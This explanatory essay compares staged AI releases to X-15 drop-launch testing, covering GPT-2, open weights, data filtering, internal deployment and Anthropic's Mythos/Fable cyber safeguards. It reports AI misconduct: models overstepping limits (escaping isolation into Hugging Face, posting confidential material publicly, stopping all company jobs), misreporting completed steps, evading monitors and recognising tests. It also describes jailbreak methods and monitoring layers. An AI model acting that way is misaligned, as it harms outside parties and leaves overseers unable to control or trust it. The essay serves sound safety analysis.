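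Software was better than people at spotting machine-written text, but text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. A simple classifier correctly identified 88% of samples for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest version. It did worse when OpenAI trained it only on text from smaller versions, so experience with a small model was an unreliable guide to a large one.

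The X-15 program also increased speed in steps, but its engineers could learn about Mach 5 only by flying close to it. OpenAI had all four versions of GPT-2 from the start and could test the largest in private. Releasing them publicly in stages added evidence about what people outside OpenAI would do with the model.

It is hard to say what evidence would have stopped the last release. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan, but it set no threshold. An X-15 crew, by contrast, knew before take-off which faults would require a return to base. OpenAI's partners then showed that GPT-2 could write believable fake news and extremist propaganda. OpenAI went ahead because it had seen little actual misuse and many good uses, such as completing programmers' code. That may well have been the right decision.

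### Students reproduce the largest model

By November, other people had built the model that OpenAI was withholding. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University, with colleagues, put the weights of their replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter version online while OpenAI's own were still private. Their post, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, argued that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to replicate.

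Solaiman and colleagues largely conceded this, writing that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, so motivated people could build the larger ones. Other groups had also released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give the community a test case of a complete staged release, so the last stage served mostly as practice for releasing later models.

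This is a serious problem for the comparison with drop-launch. When a B-52 crew turned back, nobody else dropped an X-15 in its place. OpenAI could refuse to release GPT-2's largest version, but it couldn't stop others from publishing something very similar. Replicas also get cheaper. Willison (2024) reported that by May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

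Some researchers thought the delay was a sensible precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Critics were right that OpenAI could not keep the ability scarce for long, and the harms it feared were not evident during the nine months. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, also had second thoughts, and in 2024 he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). Still, OpenAI could not have known in February how little misuse it would find, and the delay did fairly little harm to the company or its users.

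*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises a different objection, that a developer running a staged release chooses who examines its model. Outside researchers may worry about losing early access if they publish unflattering results. The review proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access.

### Copies that nobody can recall

GPT-2's weights are still public. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in an open model, it can take down the download page, but it can't delete other people's copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback".

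Outside filters don't help either, because someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers that guard a hosted model. The developer also never sees the requests, so it can't spot misuse and cut off the user. It can train the model to refuse dangerous questions, but someone who has downloaded it can fine-tune the refusals away.

A hosted model can also become an open one by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer that wants a trial period before publishing a model's weights therefore has to keep them secure until that period ends.

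A published model keeps working indefinitely in places its developer doesn't know about, whereas an X-15 in trouble came down within minutes, near waiting fire engines.

### How long a withheld ability stays scarce

Withholding an ability therefore mostly delays its appearance in open models, and the lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared their scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

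How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Barry measured cybersecurity separately and found a lag of 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. So if a developer restricts a new hacking ability to trusted defenders, those defenders might have around half a year to repair their systems before an open model has the same ability. The delay helps only defenders who can finish the repairs in time.

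Distillation can shorten the wait. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only access to the stronger model's output, so another developer can copy some of its capabilities even if the company that made it keeps the weights secure.

Suppose a company blocks its hosted model from writing attack software but lets it write and debug ordinary programs. Although the blocked answers are hard to copy, a competitor can still copy the programming skill. If it publishes the resulting model without similar protections, users may be able to use that skill for attacks. A vetted customer with trusted access could also pass on answers that the public never sees. The developer can limit copying by watching for accounts that send unusually many or systematic requests, though a determined copier can spread the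 requests over many accounts.

Distillation doesn't always transfer a dangerous ability to the new model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a small experiment in which other researchers used distillation to deliberately leave an ability out, by training the new model on filtered data. Whether an ability transfers depends on what data the person copying the model chooses to include.

### Leaving dangerous material out

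With the filters gone, any lasting protection in an open model has to be built into the weights. The most direct method is to remove dangerous texts from the training data, so that the model never learns from them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list they had drawn from biology papers relevant to bioweapons. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a weaker version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

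They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. They first had to clean up the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the cleaned-up test and just as well on unrelated subjects.

Next they attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. Earlier protections, which developers add after training, usually failed within several hundred steps, or small adjustments of the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled one of the older protections.

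O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a serious attacker could run a longer one. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP test and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce. The models were also weak by the standards of their day. And a model that hasn't memorized a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit-breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

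They also tried teaching models false biology, expecting this to be safer than leaving them ignorant. Instead, it often raised their scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the false texts still taught the models how to guess.

### Confining an ability and cutting it out

Filtering depends on someone labeling the dangerous text correctly. It also leaves no full version of the model for legitimate researchers, unless the developer pays for a second training run. Several groups have therefore tried to confine what a model learns from the dangerous text to a part they can remove.

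Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, and the model was trained on some of the other articles with that part switched off. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

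They then fine-tuned the model on biology until it did as well as one that had never lost it:

| Method | Steps to restore biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology and deleting it | 350 | 92 million |

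Biology made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or 3.7%. Restoring the deleted knowledge therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training, which is close to teaching the model the subject again. Ordinary unlearning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model until it stops giving the right answers, seems to have mostly hidden what the model knew.

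Confinement also works when some of the data is badly labelled. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed about as well on Spanish as one trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. The method slowed training by about 5%. But the models were tiny, and Wikipedia biology is only a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

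In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built models with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run gives a developer five versions, with any one module or none switched on, whereas filtering would take five runs. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, including at resisting fine-tuning. But their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien's, and they expect a stronger attacker would recover part of the ability.

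Both methods require planning before training starts. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with finished models instead in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They chose models that divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer, trained the model to send dangerous material to the new experts, and then deleted those experts. In Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, because much of the knowledge was still spread through the rest of the model. A round of ordinary unlearning then lowered the score to 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model's general-knowledge score fell by about five points, mostly on questions about biology and health.

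Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned different versions on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life sciences removed:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Best ordinary unlearning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuned with the extra experts, which were then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned after the experts were deleted | 32.4% | 63.0% |

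Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8%, but that figure applies when the developer fine-tunes the model and deletes the experts just before publishing. Someone who downloads the model can fine-tune only the cut version, so the relevant score is the 63.0% it reaches afterward. At that score, the model has regained about 65% of the original's lead over guessing, from training data that wasn't about biology. An attacker with relevant documents would presumably recover more. The protection held better for cybersecurity, where the same fine-tuning raised the cut model's score from 28.2% to 35.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original.

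These experiments favor filtering or confinement during training over repairs afterwards. They also show why the developer of an open-weight model has to test what it can do after someone has tried to restore its missing capabilities, as well as what it can do at release.

### What openness is worth

The benefits of open models are large enough to count against a policy of publishing no powerful weights at all. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Neither the broadcaster nor the farmers have to worry that a company abroad will raise its prices or withdraw the model.

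Open models also put pressure on the leading companies. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that open models can now do many of the programming tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, and that customers are benefiting from the competition.

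Safety research also depends on open weights. Jin and colleagues could add and delete experts only because other developers had published their models, and O'Brien's group released its own models for others to study. In 2019 another team argued that publishing large text generators would help people build detectors for fake news. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this benefit but replied that release also makes the misuse possible and that detectors can fail.

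Most of these benefits don't require the dangerous abilities. A speech model for Māori works just as well without virology, though a vaccine laboratory might lose a great deal without it. A developer could therefore publish a version without the risky knowledge and keep the full one on its own servers for people it has vetted. But outsiders would have trouble checking that the developer had removed that knowledge properly. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

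Before publishing, the developer could at least attack its own weights, as O'Brien's group did, with more computing power and better data than most misusers will have. It should treat the result as a minimum estimate of what attackers could achieve, because others can keep attacking the same weights for years with methods that don't exist yet.

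## Unreleased AI models in use inside the companies that build them

A developer that keeps a model from the public usually still uses it internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. This internal deployment is staged release's closest equivalent to the captive phase of a drop launch, when the rocket aircraft is still attached to its carrier.

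Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before publishing an account of it, far longer than the hour and a half or so that an X-15 spent under the wing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the card came out on 7 April.

### The work they do

Mythos was more reliable than earlier models, so Anthropic's staff gave it more freedom and checked on it less often. It wrote code, managed jobs on shared servers and directed other AI agents. Anthropic also had to judge whether this help was speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold in its policy. It concluded that the help fell short of this threshold and attributed the model's unusually large gains to other causes, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

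OpenAI had an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. According to company statements quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the model disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI also tried it on engineering problems, such as training a small language model in as few steps as possible.

Some of this work affects the systems meant to control the models. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, by a former OpenAI employee, says that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze the results of safety tests. This differs from drop-launch, where the X-15 had no part in maintaining the hooks that held it to the carrier aircraft.

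### Twenty-four hours of checks

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new version of a model as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Early results for Mythos suggested a large jump in ability, so Anthropic added a 24-hour review during which only a small group could use the model and it could not act through internal programming tools. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and interpretability (what happens inside it) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's internal coding tools and tested whether the model would steal its own weights or the company's most important encryption keys. Research leaders considered a single recommendation before allowing the model to act through the internal tools.

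This process was much like the X-15's prelaunch checklist. Testers checked the version about to go into use for the specific harm they feared, and the model stayed blocked until someone decided to unblock it.

The reviewers recommended going ahead. They found no evidence that the model had consistent aims of its own, and it refused to steal anything even under pressure. They also found that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor flagging them.

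### What the review missed

The most worrying behavior appeared only after the review. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted internal technical material on a public website against an employee's wishes. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it began using them.

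Measured against the volume of use, such behavior was rare:

| Behavior | Where Anthropic looked | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Internal use | Under 0.01% of responses |
| Clear dishonesty | Internal use | Under 0.0002% of responses |
| Putting confidential material on pages outsiders could open | Internal use | Under 0.0002% of responses |
| Trying to reach the internet when a training task forbade it | Training | About 0.05% of task attempts |
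| Succeeding in reaching it | Training | About 0.01% of task attempts |

Even these rates add up in a company that uses a model heavily. If staff and automated tools got a million responses a week from the model, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 attempts a week to get around a restriction.

The low rates also help explain why one day of testing missed the problem. If a fault appears once in every 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent trials is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Anthropic's main automated audit runs 2,300 sessions on each model, which would give about a 21% chance. Reaching 95% would take roughly 30,000 trials.

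The audit should do better than that, because each session can contain dozens of conversations, which another AI model steers toward problem behavior. But it did not imitate very long sessions on networked computers well, and the serious incidents happened in those sessions. Anthropic adds that the small test group limited the variety of situations, and that the 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for the most blatant failures. The company still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it with more realistic tests.

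OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of the company's long-running model also revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. In one case, according to the passages on thezvi, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal chat service, but it also posted them on a public site. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that could interrupt a session, and then restored limited access.

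These cases are a good argument for a period of internal use. Captive flights exposed X-15 faults that ground tests had missed, and internal use did the same for the models. Anthropic changed Mythos's training several times in response and saw no misbehavior as severe in the final version. A company that went straight from laboratory tests to general release would have discovered the same problems after customers had begun using the model.

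### Who can get hurt

The captive phase of a test flight mostly endangered the people in the air. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that internal AI use can also endanger people outside the company. A carmaker can drive a defective prototype around its own grounds without hitting a member of the public, but an AI model might escape, for example through the security code it helps to write. A laboratory that tests new pathogens is therefore a better comparison.

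One reader of the post replied that aircraft would be an even better comparison. Engineers can test the parts indoors, but eventually the whole plane has to fly, and then it can damage its surroundings. The author answered that an internal test flight had not seemed dangerous to outsiders, and that the pathogen comparison also conveyed that a containment breach might be irreparable.

Test flights can hurt people on the ground, which is one reason the X-15 flew over desert. Distance doesn't offer the same protection from a model with a network connection, which can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door. An escaped model could also go on acting, whereas a crashed aircraft does no further damage.

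According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by July 2026 models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests had got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so withholding it from the public did not protect Hugging Face.

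The models in this incident were taking a test, not doing the company's ordinary work. OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full abilities. It later found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings its ChatGPT customers get. Unlike the Bell aircraft with the leather gaskets, the X-15 was safest while it hung under the bomber with its engine off, but a model may be most dangerous inside the company, before anyone has added its safeguards.

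### Limited, logged and reversible

Developers reply that they limit internal use, keep records of it, and can stop it. OpenAI made this argument about its long-running model in a passage quoted on thezvi, where it said the limits and monitoring had let it find the problems and pause access.

Limiting the number of users helps because fewer people can trigger a failure and the company has less to monitor. But the limits tend to loosen when a model proves useful, as they did with Mythos. Anthropic compares Mythos to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

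Records are useful only if someone reads them and tells the right people. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed unauthorized behavior in late May, but its significance was not clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July, and they let the cybersecurity tests resume. An alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the team first noticed the behavior, started the investigation that uncovered the break-in. OpenAI already used monitors that read its models' written reasoning on most work by its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

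A company can withdraw an internal model, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the research model's weights, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done. The models had obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. In the earlier and much less serious case, the long-running model had posted its results publicly, and outsiders used them in six successive record-setting entries on the same problem.

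On thezvi, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and reporting the failures candidly, but objects to how the company restarted it. He thinks OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts to exceed its limits, without removing their cause. OpenAI had replayed situations in which the model previously misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, missing only minor ones. This is decent evidence about the safeguards, but OpenAI already knew about those situations, and the next model may fail differently.

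Mowshowitz's objection would matter less if an unreleased model really were captive, as a rocket aircraft is before the drop. It is more or less captive when the risk is misuse by outsiders, because criminals can't use a model until the company gives them access or someone steals it. But when the risk is harm from the model's own actions, the equivalent of the drop comes when an employee first connects it to a working network, weeks or months before any public release. Training can bring the same danger, since the models in the Hugging Face incident had learned some of their bad behavior during training.

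OpenAI now seems to accept that the checks have to start earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. It expects that rigor to be hard to match because each new level of ability brings complications that nobody has seen before.

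### What OpenAI monitors

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents reviewed each session after it ended and passed suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. This is a reasonable way to discover recurring bad behavior, but it cannot stop an action that takes a few seconds.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the more powerful Astra class, the rule covers all work with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty is now enough to stop the work, as an unlit lamp was enough to stop an X-15 launch. The company also says it has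 clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

By October, the system had four automated layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them:

- probes that read a model's internal activity
- a second AI model that reviews what the first one does
- an AI agent that looks into suspicious cases
- a further automated investigation

People then respond to what these layers find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. In November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

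The B-52's launch panel operator watched one X-15 on two screens. OpenAI has far too much traffic for people to watch this way, so software, some of it AI, does most of the monitoring. Oversight therefore depends on how well that software works, and companies can easily overstate how well they have tested it. Three days after publishing its separate risk assessment of Mythos, Anthropic (2026) corrected it to clarify that its simulated attacks had tested one key component of its monitoring, not the whole system.

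### Models that recognize a test

An AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos's internal activity in its main set of behavior tests and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave when doing real work.

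Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *p*. If it recognizes a share *r* of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of (1 − *r*)*p*. The true rate would be about 1.4 times the measured one if *r* were 29%, and ten times if *r* were 90%.

On these assumptions, 29% would not be disastrous, and Anthropic thinks the rate is low enough that, with its other evidence, it can understand the model reasonably well. But the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognize every test. The most extreme scenarios, which are designed to reveal the worst behavior, may be the easiest to recognize. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure doesn't show whether the problem is growing.

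Reading a model's written reasoning isn't always enough to detect what it is considering. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs that Mythos was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. This is one reason to probe a model's internal activity as well as monitor its text.

During the 24-hour review, Anthropic ran some tests on a version of Mythos in which it had suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognizing a test. This can reveal behavior that the model doesn't show when it recognizes a test, but the results come from a slightly altered model.

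Anthropic has also made its scenarios more realistic. Its automated audit can now give the model real tools on isolated computers and copies of the company's own code, and can start from actual work sessions. Anthropic keeps many scenarios private to keep them out of later models' training data, but this makes the tests harder for outsiders to judge. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) included simulated deployment and monitoring of real internal use alongside the company's standard tests.

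More realistic tests require more of what made internal use risky, such as long sessions, working tools and access to valuable systems. X-15 crews could test under real conditions with the engine off. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably to replay old work on isolated computers, although the Hugging Face incident shows that the isolation also needs testing.

### How much outside testers get to see

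Outside testers could catch some of what a company overlooks, but they often have little time and limited access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper distinguishes three degrees of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the tester examine them fully and retrain the model.

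A tester's access affects whether they can deal with a model recognizing that it is being tested. Anthropic got its 29% figure by looking inside the model. A black-box tester might see signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, if the company shares it, but could not look for recognition that the model doesn't write down. More time also lets testers design their own methods and repeat surprising results.

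Companies have some reason to be cautious about wider access, because testers could leak trade secrets or details of how the safeguards work, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised document rooms. They would reserve the deepest access for cases such as a sharp jump in a model's abilities or a release decision that depends on the test results.

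Outside testing proved useful with Mythos. Most of Anthropic's own results showed the model behaving better than its predecessors. External tests, however, found that when shown a record of itself already sabotaging its safeguards, the model was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring that began on 21 July 2026. One employee of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried it out. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it did not assess the changes OpenAI was already making.

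This was a pilot, and by then the unreleased models had been in use for months. The 24-hour review of Mythos came before internal use, but Anthropic's own specialists did it. Outside reviewers who start shortly before a public release can still help prevent misuse by customers, but they are too late to check whether the company should have started using the model internally.

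## Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models: abilities reserved for vetted users, 2026

Six weeks after its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided to give the model to selected organizations but not the public while it worked on safeguards. It then publicly released a successor with the most dangerous abilities blocked, and kept an unblocked version for users it had vetted. This is probably the closest any AI release has come to a drop-launch.

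### Nine weeks of selected partners

Anthropic was worried about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tests had run five million times. Such discoveries can help defenders repair the software or attackers break into it.

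Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. It began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, much as X-15 pilots flew with small interim engines until the larger one was ready.

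By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in industries such as power, water and health care. It chose organizations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

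On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters, some of which are switched off in Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Public access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None to models of this class | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organizations |
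| 2 June | None | Mythos Preview, for about 200 organizations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may search source code for flaws | Mythos 5.1 |
| 6 October | Fable 5.1 | Three tiers of access, open to applicants |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

### One request allowed, one blocked

Anthropic describes the cybersecurity filter in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes conversations that look suspicious to a classifier, which decides whether to block them based partly on the probe's result. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, imitations of likely jailbreaks, and attacks its own automated systems invented.

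A programmer might ask Fable 5 to repair a memory error that a colleague has already found. Anthropic lists this kind of repair as benign, along with debugging and installing patches, so the filter should allow the request and Fable should answer with its full ability.

Suppose someone asks for a program that uses the same error to take over a server. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use, so the probe should flag the conversation and the classifier should block it. In Claude's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 then responds, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may refuse. A company that uses Fable through the programming interface gets a refusal with a reason, unless it has set up the same fallback.

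A vetted customer could send the second request to Mythos 5, where the cyber block was off, and get the full model's answer. The filter is harder to get right than an interlock on SpaceShipTwo's tail would have been, because it has to infer a request's purpose from text.

Requests to look for unknown flaws are the hardest to classify, since attackers and defenders both start by looking for them. In July Anthropic said it aimed to block only discoveries that other widely available models could not make. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 let everyone search source code for flaws from September. Anthropic's limit therefore depends partly on what its competitors have released. This differs from the X-15, whose crews had no reason to accept a lower oxygen pressure because another aircraft flew with one.

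### Why biology was stricter

At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. Anthropic had judged that the model fell short of its second threshold for biological weapons, which is the ability to replace the few world-class specialists. It found this much less clear than for earlier models.

One reason for Anthropic's caution was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such a specialist produced better plans than any team with one. Graders thought that without AI the plans would have taken an average of about 72 working days. Six teams are too few to prove that the model had made specialist knowledge unnecessary.

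Anthropic tested how well the model could predict the effect of genetic changes on the assembly of the outer shells of viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model did this better than software built for protein problems, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. This ability would be useful for developing treatments, but it might also be useful for designing a dangerous virus.

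### How much the fallback takes away

Falling back to Opus 4.8 protects people only if Opus 4.8 is much less dangerous. Anthropic tested the models on several cybersecurity tasks, running Mythos 5 without its safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a full exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| Share of steps completed toward exploits for Chrome's engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
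| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing a known flaw, but far worse at turning flaws into working exploits. The fallback therefore removes mostly the ability that worried Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) goes too far in reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning to complete high-risk requests, because it sometimes produced the Firefox exploit. (The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's usual defenses, so a real attack would be harder.)

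With its filters on, Fable 5 triggered them in 407 of 410 attempts at the Chrome test. This took an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model had often been working for a while before the filters caught the attempt.

Anthropic also has to keep the fallback model weak while its other models improve. In June it planned to use the latest Opus model as the fallback. In November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, blocked cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5.5 was available. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test on which September's restricted Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7%, so using it as the fallback would have required another strong filter. But as Fable improves and the fallback doesn't, users whose harmless requests trigger the filter lose more.

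### A thousand hours of attempts

Before the release, Anthropic invited outsiders to break the cyber filter and paid for successful jailbreaks. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all of the blocked tasks. Anthropic said at launch that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found none.

According to the system card, Anthropic ran a public contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. The contest had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, and Anthropic estimated that these took on the order of 1,000 hours in total. That is about 36 seconds per attempt, so most were probably quick. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single simple task.

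A private contest on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. By the usual statistical rule, if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. Jailbreak attempts are not really independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and can reuse a success until Anthropic notices. The contestants also had no direct programming access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block.

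Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to finish a short hacking task. It could rewind the conversation and break the task into harmless-looking pieces. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. These results are better evidence than the contest hours because they compare the filters under the same attack. But the tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic built both the attacker and the filter.

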